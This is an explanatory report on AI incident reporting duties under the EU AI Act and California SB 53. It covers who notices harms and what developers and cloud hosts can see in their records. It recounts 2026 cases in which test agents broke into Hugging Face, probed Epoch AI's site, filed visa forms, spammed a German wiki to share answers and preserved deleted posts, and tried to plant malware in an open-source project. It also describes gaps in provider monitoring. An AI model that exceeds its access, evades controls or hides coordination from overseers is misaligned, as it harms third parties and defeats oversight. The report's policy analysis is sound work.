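# AI incidents first seen by deployers, cloud providers and users: who notices, who must be told, and whether a responding agency hears in time

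## Who sees an AI incident and who has to report it

An AI incident is an event in which the use or failure of an AI system harms people, their rights, property or the environment. Governments have begun to require reports of the most serious incidents, as they have long done for air accidents and faulty medical devices. The two most relevant laws are the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation amended in July 2026, and California's SB 53, a September 2025 statute on the most powerful AI models. The United States has no general federal counterpart, as the Reuters reporters Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* They were writing two months after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

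Both laws put the main duty to report on the companies that build AI. But a business that uses the system, a cloud company or an injured person may notice the harm days or weeks before those companies do. Most of them do not have to report it under either law.

### One incident, six parties

Suppose an online pharmacy uses a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on its own, to tidy its order database. A software company sells the agent under its own brand. The agent's model comes from a large AI developer, and a cloud company runs it on its servers. The agent deletes the orders along with the backups. Several hundred parcels never leave the warehouse, and a patient who needed one of them ends up in hospital.

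The pharmacy example is invented, but similar deletions have happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists a recent case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code.

The company that trained the model is the developer. EU law uses the term "provider" for whoever puts a model or a system on the market under its own name, so the example has two providers, the developer for the model and the software company for the agent. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, contains the definitions. The software company is a "downstream provider" because it builds a system around a model. The pharmacy is a "deployer", an organisation or person that uses an AI system under its own authority. The Act exempts people who use AI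 for purely personal ends. Its list of operators does not include cloud hosts. A host that makes whole AI systems available on the EU market may count as a "distributor", but one that only rents out computing power probably does not.

| Party | What it can observe | Duty under the EU AI Act | Duty under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's behaviour in tests and on its own servers; little of what happens at the pharmacy | Report serious incidents, if the model is a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Report critical safety incidents, if the model is a frontier model |
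| Downstream provider (the software company) | The agent's instructions, tools and faults across many customers | Report serious incidents, if the agent is a high-risk system | None |
| Deployer (the pharmacy) | Missing orders, logs, complaints | Tell the provider, then the authorities, if the agent is a high-risk system; applies from December 2027 at the earliest | None |
| Host (the cloud company) | Accounts and traffic; how much content depends on the contract | None as a host | None |
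| User (the employee who gave the instruction) | The exchange with the agent and its immediate result | None personally | None |
| Affected party (the patient) | A missing parcel and an illness | None | None |

When an AI system harms a patient, the patient knows about the harm but has no reason to suspect the system. The developer, who knows the model well, has no reason to suspect that a patient was harmed. Everyone between them has some of the information. Wei and Heim expect information about AI incidents in general to be scattered along the supply chain in this way.

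People also tend to complain to the business they dealt with directly. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had trouble with a product. Of these, 81% reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency (some told more than one). The poll did not concern AI, but it suggests that users will usually report an AI incident to the business that served them, and that a regulator relying on users' reports will wait a long time to hear of it.

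### What the law counts as an incident

There is no agreed definition of an AI incident. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses the word only for events that cause actual harm and calls a potentially harmful event a "hazard". Wei and Heim use "incident" more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm as well as those that did. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If the pharmacy had found a spare backup and sent the parcels out by noon, the deletion would have been a near miss. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary EU code for developers of the most capable general models, defines a near miss similarly, but ties it to serious incidents under the EU's AI Act.

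A reporting duty legally requires a particular party to give a particular body certain information within a set time after a triggering event. Much of the trouble with AI incidents comes from that trigger.

The AI Act's reporting duty covers "serious incidents", which Article 3(49) defines as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to one of four kinds of harm. The Act gives few thresholds, and the best available guide to them is the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which is not binding.

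- The first is a person's death or serious harm to a person's health. The draft includes life-threatening illness, even temporary impairment of a bodily function, and any condition that puts someone in hospital.
- The second is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, meaning the facilities and networks behind essential services. The disruption must be both serious and irreversible. Having to rebuild physical plant would qualify as irreversible, and so would the loss of essential records that nobody can restore.
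- The third is a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights. The word "serious" is missing here, but the draft reads the clause narrowly and would require reports only of significant interference on a large scale, such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity.
- The fourth is serious harm to property or the environment. For property, the draft asks whether the damage has left the thing unfit for its purpose, and sets a floor of 5% of the purchase price. For the environment it has no figure and points to the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage.

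The word "indirectly" broadens that definition considerably. Under the draft's test, an AI failure causes a harm if the harm would probably not have happened without it, so a faulty scan reading that misleads a doctor counts. The pharmacy case would therefore seem to meet the test, because without the deletion the patient would probably not have missed the medicine and ended up in hospital.

Yet the software company may not have to report. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers only high-risk systems. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm White & Case, lists these as uses such as biometrics, employment, education and law enforcement, plus safety components of regulated products. A general coding agent is unlikely to be on that list. The developer has a separate duty if its model belongs to the Act's top class, general-purpose models with systemic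 risk. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. The developer is therefore probably the only company in the example that has to report in Europe, though it is the furthest from the pharmacy.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, left the four harms unchanged but postponed most high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The postponement covers the deployer's duty but not Article 73, which took effect on 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are also postponed, so it is doubtful that any provider owes an Article 73 report today.

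SB 53 works with a much higher bar. It applies to "frontier models", general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its term for a reportable event is "critical safety incident", which New York and Illinois law also use. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has four categories:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
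2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage, and if the model contributes in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user.
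3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its own developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The pharmacy incident falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion, so SB 53 could cover it only under the third category, which requires a "loss of control" but only one injured person. The statute does not define "loss of control." The term hardly fits an agent that carried out a badly worded instruction, but it may fit one that kept deleting after the engineer told it to stop.

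Only the fourth category requires no harm, and it concerns behaviour that a developer is best placed to see. Earlier versions of the bill were broader, but a California Legislature analysis records amendments that narrowed some categories to events that "actually result in harm". This reduces developers' paperwork, but it also means the state won't receive reports of most near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, but if the ratios are roughly similar, a rule limited to grave harm will miss most of the available warnings.

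### Why the duty falls on developers

California's legislators found that not all developers were voluntarily reporting consistently or sufficiently, and that public authorities need to hear promptly about emerging dangers. They also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that are not at the frontier of AI development. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives the purposes of reporting as early detection, accountability, quick action and public trust.

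The practical case is stronger than those formulas suggest. The pharmacy can describe what the agent did but cannot explain why, because it has neither the training records nor the means to test the model. Article 73 therefore requires the provider to follow its report with an investigation, a risk assessment and corrective action, most of which a deployer could not do. A developer that keeps control of its model can also correct it for every customer at once, while the pharmacy can switch off only its own agent. This argument fails for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer cannot recall the copies. Finally, a regulator can monitor and fine a few large developers, but not every business that has bought a chatbot.

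Evidence from older industries offers some support for mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers, who are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database. They also cite a finding that identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general.

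The same paper describes a less encouraging precedent from car safety. When the US road safety regulator's requirements were unclear, car makers denied that defects existed and gave misleading answers to its questions. One of them later recalled vehicles for the fault in question. An AI developer likewise has to judge whether its own model caused the harm, and it has an interest in concluding that it did not.

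### A clock that starts with the developer's knowledge

The weakness of these rules is that the deadlines depend on what the company knows. A provider under Article 73 must report immediately once it has established a likely causal link, and at the latest 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident (ten for a death, two for critical infrastructure). A frontier developer in California has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the EU code for general-purpose models, which is more exact, the time runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer that heard about the hospital stay would therefore face no deadline under the code until it also learned that its own model had deleted the orders.

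Suppose the pharmacy needs 20 days to trace the loss to the agent and tell the software company, which needs another ten to alert the developer. The developer can then file on day 45 and still be on time. If the pharmacy blames a careless employee instead, the developer hears nothing and never has to file. Article 73 could be read as starting the deadline earlier, because it counts from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. However, the Commission's draft guidance counts the provider's 15 days from when the provider itself becomes aware.

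The EU and California rules both include ways for developers and authorities to learn of incidents that others notice. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must report an incident to the provider first and then to the authorities, though only for high-risk systems and only once the postponed rules apply. Developers that sign the EU code commit to monitoring media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to opening reporting channels for downstream developers, users and third parties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). In California, a frontier developer must publish a way for people to contact it when it releases a new model, and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must accept reports from the public.

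These provisions are sensible, but they all assume a well-informed outsider. A patient who thinks the post was late has no reason to use a contact form on the developer's website.

Anyone outside the developer who comes across such a harm therefore has to answer several questions, roughly in order. The first is whether an AI system was involved at all, or whether an employee or an ordinary bug deleted the orders. If it was AI, the next is whose model it was, since the company whose brand is on the agent may not have trained any model. The outsider then has to work out whether to tell the seller, the developer, a regulator or the police, and by when, given that the law may set the outsider no deadline while the damage continues. The last question is whether anyone will act on the report. In California, Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

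## Four incidents of 2026 and who noticed them first

By mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and datasets for anyone to download, knew that an AI system had broken into its servers, but not whose system it was. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running the system and did not know that it had broken into Hugging Face. The two companies learned only on 20 July, partly by luck, that they were investigating the same event.

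Three smaller cases involved a research group's website, a US government visa form and an almost abandoned German wiki. The wiki's moderator deleted the agents' posts as spam, and the visa office may not have noticed anything.

### Hugging Face

The first signs appeared two months before the break-in, and only people inside OpenAI could have seen most of them. OpenAI's 26 August technical report dates its agents' first activity on Hugging Face to 13 May. An agent in a training run was missing a file, so it searched Hugging Face's website and tried to get the file with a user's access token that was already publicly exposed. On 26 May, other agents found six exposed tokens and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July break-in.

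Hugging Face's July notice mentions only that month's intrusion. The May activity would have been hard to spot because using a working token, running a few searches and creating a repository look much like normal use of the site. OpenAI's report came 15 weeks after the first search.

Around the end of May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the research systems. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal server that supplies software packages. The next day, investigators found signs that an intruder had gained administrator access to the server. OpenAI took it offline, and on 6 July reported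 a flaw in the server's software to its maker, JFrog. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several of these warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents. OpenAI therefore had evidence of trouble about six weeks before any outsider could have had much, but nobody there had worked out what it meant.

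On 8 July, agents began leaving their test environment for the open internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company's own anomaly-detection system flagged the intrusion, using a language model to separate real warnings from noise. The security team then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, finishing in hours what would usually take days. The team had first tried commercial frontier models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests full of attack code, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on the company's own machines.

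Few victims could do that. An online pharmacy has no such log, and probably nobody who would know how to use one. Even Hugging Face may have lost some time, because the intrusion ran over a weekend. The company listed better alerting among its repairs, so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

The company was sure that an AI system had carried out the attack but said it did not know which model the system used. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated or an open-weight model with no restrictions, but neither was correct. OpenAI was operating the agents itself, with safeguards deliberately reduced for a test. They were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and on an unreleased research model.

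Hugging Face had reasonably assumed that it was dealing with an attacker, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. According to the security firm Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*, Reuters found that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI recognised its own agent as the source. When the FBI first heard of the incident, it did not have the name of the responsible developer.

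OpenAI did get in touch on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. (The programmer Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.) On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but at first nobody linked it to Hugging Face.

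Investigators followed that activity to an account on an outside service where the agents had been storing files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them because the intruder had used them in the attack. It added that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account.

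The next day OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping it on Hugging Face's systems. Both points are fair, but OpenAI's discovery was narrower than the statement implies. The 19 July alert concerned what the agents were doing to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI later said was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's servers alone that weekend, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn that its models were responsible.

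Hugging Face's evidence contained a pointer to OpenAI, but on 16 July the company still described the model as unknown. It may not have found the server's name by then, or it may have thought the server belonged to another victim, which would have been a sensible guess. A reliable way to identify agents, which some people have proposed, might have saved several days.

Attribution took about a week from the day Hugging Face stopped the intrusion. That was faster than in the wiki case, but it required two companies with capable security teams that were willing to share their findings. On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services, and it promised to keep notifying the services' owners directly. Some of those owners may not have known until then.

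OpenAI may not have had to report any of this to a government. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the California, New York and Illinois laws arguably did not cover it.

### Epoch AI's website

In October, AI agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, and impersonated members of its staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The three separate events involved a company named Trajectory Labs and happened during an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The agents accessed no private data.

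Here the victim published the account and could name the company involved. Its summary does not identify the first observer, give the time it took to trace the agents, or mention a report to any authority. The EU and California rules probably did not require a report, since there was no injury and no data was stolen.

The case adds an outside tester, a party that the reporting laws hardly address. A testing company typically runs someone else's model on its own machines, often with fewer safeguards than the public version has. It can see what the agents do, sometimes better than the developer can. But SB 53 places its reporting duty on frontier developers, a category that doesn't include firms that only test models.

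The UK government's AI Security Institute ran tests from 25 to 28 July in which it deliberately gave agents internet access. In 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of them directed at real people and organisations (report quoted in Willison, 2026).

In the most serious incident, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project, using a second account to vouch for its own work. A person outside the institute warned publicly that the contribution contained malware and that nobody should accept it. That person was a useful first observer and only had to recognise the malware, not identify who or what had written it. The institute knew which models it had been testing and had published its account of the incident by 5 August.

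OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have each disclosed incidents involving the same testing company, Irregular. In several of them, a test environment that should have been sealed off had a working internet connection. If one contractor's mistake can affect four developers' models, that contractor should be among the first to give warning, but none of the four disclosures that Willison collected came from Irregular.

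### The visa applications

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported the next case itself in a blog post on Friday 9 October. The post described some of its agents' activity without naming the websites they had used. In a passage that Willison reproduces, The New York Times cited two people with knowledge of the events, who said the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the State Department's website. The department processed none of them.

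As far as the public record shows, the developer was the first to notice. It could attribute the incident immediately because the logs were of its own agents. The delay that matters in such a case is the time between the event and someone checking the logs. The Times passage gives no filing dates, so that delay can't be calculated from it. It is also unclear from the passage whether Anthropic told the State Department before it told the public.

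The department probably could not have noticed the incident on its own from the forms. Applicants presumably abandon forms all the time, so a half-finished application would not have looked unusual. The department did not process these applications, so no official had to call an applicant, which might have revealed that the person did not exist. The lack of visible harm left the department with almost nothing to notice, and a law that requires reports only when there is harm would hardly have applied.

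Developers can find such cases only if they search for them. Anthropic had searched once before, in July, prompted by OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unreported for about three months.

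In one of the three, Claude had published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Automated scanners removed the package after an hour, which they could do without tracing its origin.

Self-reporting also depends on what the developer considers worth reporting. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, during a test that Irregular was running. Google knew about this in July and disclosed it in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. It explained that the model had caused the companies no harm and had stopped each time once it determined that the company was real. That is a defensible reason for not alarming the public, but a poor one for not telling other developers and testers about a fault that they might share and that several of them did share by July.

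### The German wiki

Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that on 24 May OpenAI's agents began posting lists of links on DSEWiki, a dormant wiki for German software developers. The agents were working on timed research tasks and used the wiki to pass each other answers. On 2 June a moderator noticed the posts and removed them as spam. Two weeks later the agents returned and made about 13,000 edits in a week. The moderator kept deleting pages in alphabetical order. One agent posted a notice about this, and the agents began keeping backup copies under names starting with ZZZ.

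The moderator was the first known observer and had a better view of the agents than anyone outside OpenAI. But spam on old wikis is very common, and moderators normally just delete it. No law required the moderator to tell anyone, and it is unclear whom they would have told.

The activity stopped on 22 June, except for a last burst on 1 and 2 July. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, somebody there may have noticed the problem in June, but the training run could just as well have ended on schedule.

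Four outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, made the case public on 4 September. Nobody had tipped them off; they had started looking for traces of other AI agents on the internet after the Hugging Face break-in. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of websites an agent might be able to write on, and then searched the likely ones. Their report came 94 days after the moderator's first clean-up.

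Reuters reported the same day, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people told Reuters that colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the internal inquiry. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

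Willison could not see why a company would try to hide something when the evidence was on public websites. But it had been there since May, and the only person known to have reacted to it had treated it as spam. Fortune (2026) noted that the case renewed scrutiny of how open AI companies are about their models' failures. Larsen told Axios that OpenAI should have reported the incident immediately.

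Once people knew what to look for, they found more signs of agent activity within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the team's data to his own AI agent and had it search for the odd names and stock phrases that the wiki agents used. He belongs to a group of volunteers who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds are only a handful of posts, and much of the evidence has not been independently confirmed. For most of the sites, the volunteers cannot tell which company was running the agents. At the time, OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki incident, and it promised a framework for disclosing similar events.

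Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, describes some of the websites the agents reached. A high school teacher's chemistry wiki received close to 30 edits between May and July. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times, leaving their queries and somebody's access key in a public log. The article mentions no complaint from the teacher or the university. The requests to Vanderbilt should have been easier to notice than the edits to a class wiki during the summer holidays, yet an outside researcher was the one who publicly connected them with the agents.

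Size and expertise don't guarantee early detection either. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own sites after the German case and found edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries, which it attributed to OpenAI's agents. The edits to Wikipedia's test pages seem to have begun on 12 May. Willison wrote about the findings in early October, nearly five months later. Wikimedia has engineers, logs and a large community that watches for vandalism, but it made the attribution only once it had a reason to look.

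### What the observers had to go on

| Incident | First known observer | From that observation to attribution | Who heard of it | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face, which saw an intrusion by AI agents | About a week | Law enforcement and the public, from Hugging Face; then Hugging Face and the public, from OpenAI | Arguably not, under the three state laws |
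| Epoch AI, October | Not given in Epoch AI's summary | Not given | The public, from Epoch AI | Probably not |
| Visa applications, disclosed in October | Anthropic, which saw its own agents' activity | None | The public, from Anthropic; the press named the site | Probably not |
| German wiki, May to July | A moderator, who saw spam | 94 days to the public report; OpenAI knew some weeks sooner | Nobody outside OpenAI, as far as is known, until the researchers published | Probably not |

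Of the recipients whose first reaction is on record, only Hugging Face recognised an AI system at work. It had unusual advantages, since AI is its business, it keeps detailed security logs, and the intruders took thousands of actions in a few days. The wiki's moderator saw the agents' behaviour just as directly but had no reason to think of OpenAI. A rule asking recipients to report "AI incidents" would have prompted a report from Hugging Face, which reported anyway, but not from the moderator.

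Better detection by victims would help less with attribution. Hugging Face had reconstructed most of the attack by 16 July but still could not identify the model. OpenAI had the missing evidence, but it needed Hugging Face's answer about the revoked credentials to be sure of what it had found. The companies made the connection through a routine request between their security teams, with no reporting law or public agency involved.

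These four cases cannot show how often victims notice an incident. All four became public because somebody noticed and then published, so they exclude any incident that nobody noticed. The same four stories might have appeared whether agents had strayed onto 20 websites in 2026 or 20,000. The later discoveries on class wikis and at Wikimedia suggest that the unnoticed share is large, but somebody eventually found those too.

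To estimate a detection rate, someone would have to use the operators' logs to list every outside system the agents touched, then ask each owner what they had noticed before anyone told them. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs and the AI Security Institute's count of 19 instances in 122 attempts begin such a list. They measure how often agents went wrong in particular tests, and the institute gave its agents internet access by design. The share of owners who noticed anything is still unknown.

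## What hosts and application builders can see, and how an outsider identifies the model

OpenAI held the records that could identify Hugging Face's intruder. When a misbehaving agent harms another business, the developer, a cloud company or the software firm that built the agent may hold the records, or nobody may. This depends on a contract that the harmed business has never seen.

The records that matter are the prompts, the outputs, the account that paid for them, the agent's tool actions and the network logs. The prompts are everything an application sends to the model, including the application's standing instructions. Tool actions include running commands and changing files. The network logs show which machine contacted which, and when.

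| Record | Developer's own service | Cloud company's service | No-retention contract | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Application builder; developer, for some models | Application builder; host, for some models; developer, in a few cases | Application builder, if it saves them; developer or host only for flagged material | Whoever runs the model |
| Account identity | Developer knows the builder, but rarely the builder's customers | Host | Developer or host | Nobody, unless the operator rents its machines |
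| Tool actions | Owner of the machine where the tools run | Same | Same | Operator |
| Network logs | Owner of that machine, its network company and the sites it contacts | Same | Same | Same |
| Who can detect misuse | Developer and builder | Host and builder | Developer or host while a request is running; builder at any time | Operator and victims |
| Who can detect a malfunction | Builder and deployer, mostly | Same | Same | Operator and victims |

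### The developer's own service

Anthropic sells direct access to its Claude models through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send prompts and receive outputs. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not keep these prompts and outputs by default, except those of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which it keeps for 30 days. If its automated safety systems flag an exchange with any model, Anthropic may keep it for up to two years.

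The account record identifies the company that signed up for the API. In the pharmacy example, that company is the software company selling the agent, and the developer has probably never heard of the pharmacy.

Developers see even less of what an agent does. Anthropic's command-line, text-editing, browser and computer-control tools run on the customer's side. Anthropic receives the command the model wrote and whatever result the application sends back, but the files and screenshots stay with the customer. However, Anthropic runs its code-execution containers itself and holds their data for up to 30 days, and it stores transcripts of the agents it hosts until the customer deletes them.

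This makes misuse easier to detect than malfunction. A request for help with ransomware looks suspicious wherever it comes from, but the command that deleted the pharmacy's orders looks like routine deletion of old data to anyone who doesn't know the pharmacy still needed the orders. The monitoring that Anthropic and the big hosts describe mainly looks for customers who break the rules, which the pharmacy had not done.

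The software company can see more, because it writes the agent's instructions, receives every output and can record what the tools did and for which customer. It also has many customers, so it could notice a pattern if a second one lost a database. But it can only do this if it has kept the records. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* advises, but does not require, customers on Microsoft's cloud to log their activity for at least 30 days. If the agent runs on the pharmacy's own machines, the logs may never reach the software company.

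### The same model from a cloud company

Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers run other companies' models on its Bedrock platform. The developers of most of these models cannot see any of the traffic, because they have no access to the accounts where the models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Often AWS does not keep the traffic either. For example, it retains none for Claude Opus 4.8, whatever setting the customer picks, according to its *Data retention*.

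AWS keeps more of the traffic from the strongest models. To use Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2, a customer must let AWS keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and allow its staff to review them. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated tools examine all the retained Fable traffic, and AWS employees may look at whatever those tools flag. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days.

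AWS does not share this content with the developer. If it suspects a violation, it emails the customer and may suspend them if they don't respond. It may report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or to an authority. Its documentation does not describe a similar process for telling Anthropic or OpenAI what a review found.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Bedrock customers had to agree to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, and AWS warned them that the data would leave its security boundary. The security research firm Securosis complained that without that boundary, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features. AWS has since turned the sharing option into a legacy setting that shares no data, and AWS staff now do the reviewing.

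Customers presumably prefer this, but it moves the evidence away from the company that has to report under SB 53. If an AWS reviewer sees signs of a critical safety incident and nobody at AWS tells Anthropic, then Anthropic has not discovered the incident, and its 15 days to report it don't begin.

Google gives model developers more access to customer data. Google Cloud classes Claude's Fable and Mythos models and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models as "Advanced AI". It keeps logs of all their prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and both Google and the developers run automated tools over the logs. Customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must also agree to share the data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Yet Anthropic states that retained data on Google's platform stays in Google's environment. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's tools examine the logs where Google stores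 them, but a customer could not tell from the companies' documentation whether Anthropic employees can read the logs.

Google Cloud leaves prompt logging off by default for other companies' models outside that class. Google may log suspicious prompts to most of its own Gemini models for up to 90 days, but it exempts customers who have signed a master agreement, probably including many of the biggest.

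On Microsoft's cloud, what each company can see depends on whose model the customer picks. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models itself and promises, in terms last revised in October 2025, that OpenAI cannot see the prompts or outputs. Microsoft's systems check for suspicious patterns, and authorised employees can look up individual flagged requests. With Claude, Microsoft handles sign-in and access, while Anthropic operates the model, processes the data and also reviews flagged content, even when the model runs on Microsoft's machines. I doubt many purchasing departments consider that switching from GPT to Claude on the same Microsoft account changes which company could notice a problem.

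### Contracts under which nobody keeps the prompts

Under a zero data retention agreement, the developer or host does not store prompts and outputs after the model answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reason to want one. On Bedrock, an administrator can forbid retention across a whole organisation with a single policy.

Automated checks can still run while a request is being processed, and Anthropic may keep whatever they flag. Microsoft lets approved customers turn off storage and human review for OpenAI's models, but it may continue automated review. Microsoft conceded in an earlier version of its guidance that detection "may be less accurate" without the human reviewers.

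A developer or host that doesn't retain prompts and outputs can't look back at them later. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work, and each looks fairly harmless alone. Accident investigators have the same problem. If the pharmacy's complaint arrives three weeks late, the developer may still have usage and billing data showing that the software company's account was busy that night, but it cannot see what the account was doing.

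These confidentiality agreements do not stop the application builder from keeping its own copies, so the builder's logs may be the only full record. A regulator that wanted to make such incidents traceable could start with builders, without changing the agreements.

Anthropic no longer offers zero data retention for its strongest models without its express authorisation. On Bedrock, AWS grants zero retention to members of the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme, but only until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep their Fable traffic for up to 30 days too. The plan is for those customers to control the encryption keys and the storage.

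### Open weights

When someone downloads a model's weights and runs them on their own machines, the developer has no account record, receives no prompts and cannot shut the model off.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite University of Toronto research as a warning. In June 2026, researchers there showed that publicly available models running locally could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer would learn about it from the news.

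A hosted model is far easier to withdraw than one that users have downloaded, because nobody can revoke access to copies on users' own drives. Three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 appeared on Bedrock, Anthropic cited a US export control directive and asked AWS to revoke every user's access, the software news site InfoQ (2026) reported.

Many businesses use open models through a host that could monitor their use, but hosts seem to monitor open models less than other models. AWS excludes four of OpenAI's open-weight models from the retention it applies to OpenAI's other models, and Google's logging for open models is off by default. If an operator rents bare servers, the cloud company has an account name, a payment record and traffic volumes, but normally no prompts. If the operator owns the servers, outsiders have only what the internet provider and the victims recorded.

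### From the damage to the developer

Attribution means establishing that an AI model caused or took part in an event, and identifying the model's developer. It takes four steps: separating AI action from human or ordinary software action, identifying the application, identifying the model and its version, and finding someone at the developer who will answer.

A deployer can often complete the first step by looking up which account issued the harmful command. The pharmacy's database log will show the agent's account if the agent had its own login, but an employee's account if the agent used that employee's login.

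Someone attacked from outside has to work from behaviour. On 10 May 2026, the security firm Sysdig recorded an intruder that broke into a programming notebook exposed to the internet, stole cloud credentials and copied an internal database. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, gives four reasons for thinking that an AI agent composed the final stage as it went along:

- It tried to copy a table called "credential", although nothing on the machine suggested that the database had one. It seems to have guessed from what such databases usually contain.
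- A planning note in Chinese, meaning "see what else we can do", had slipped in among the commands.
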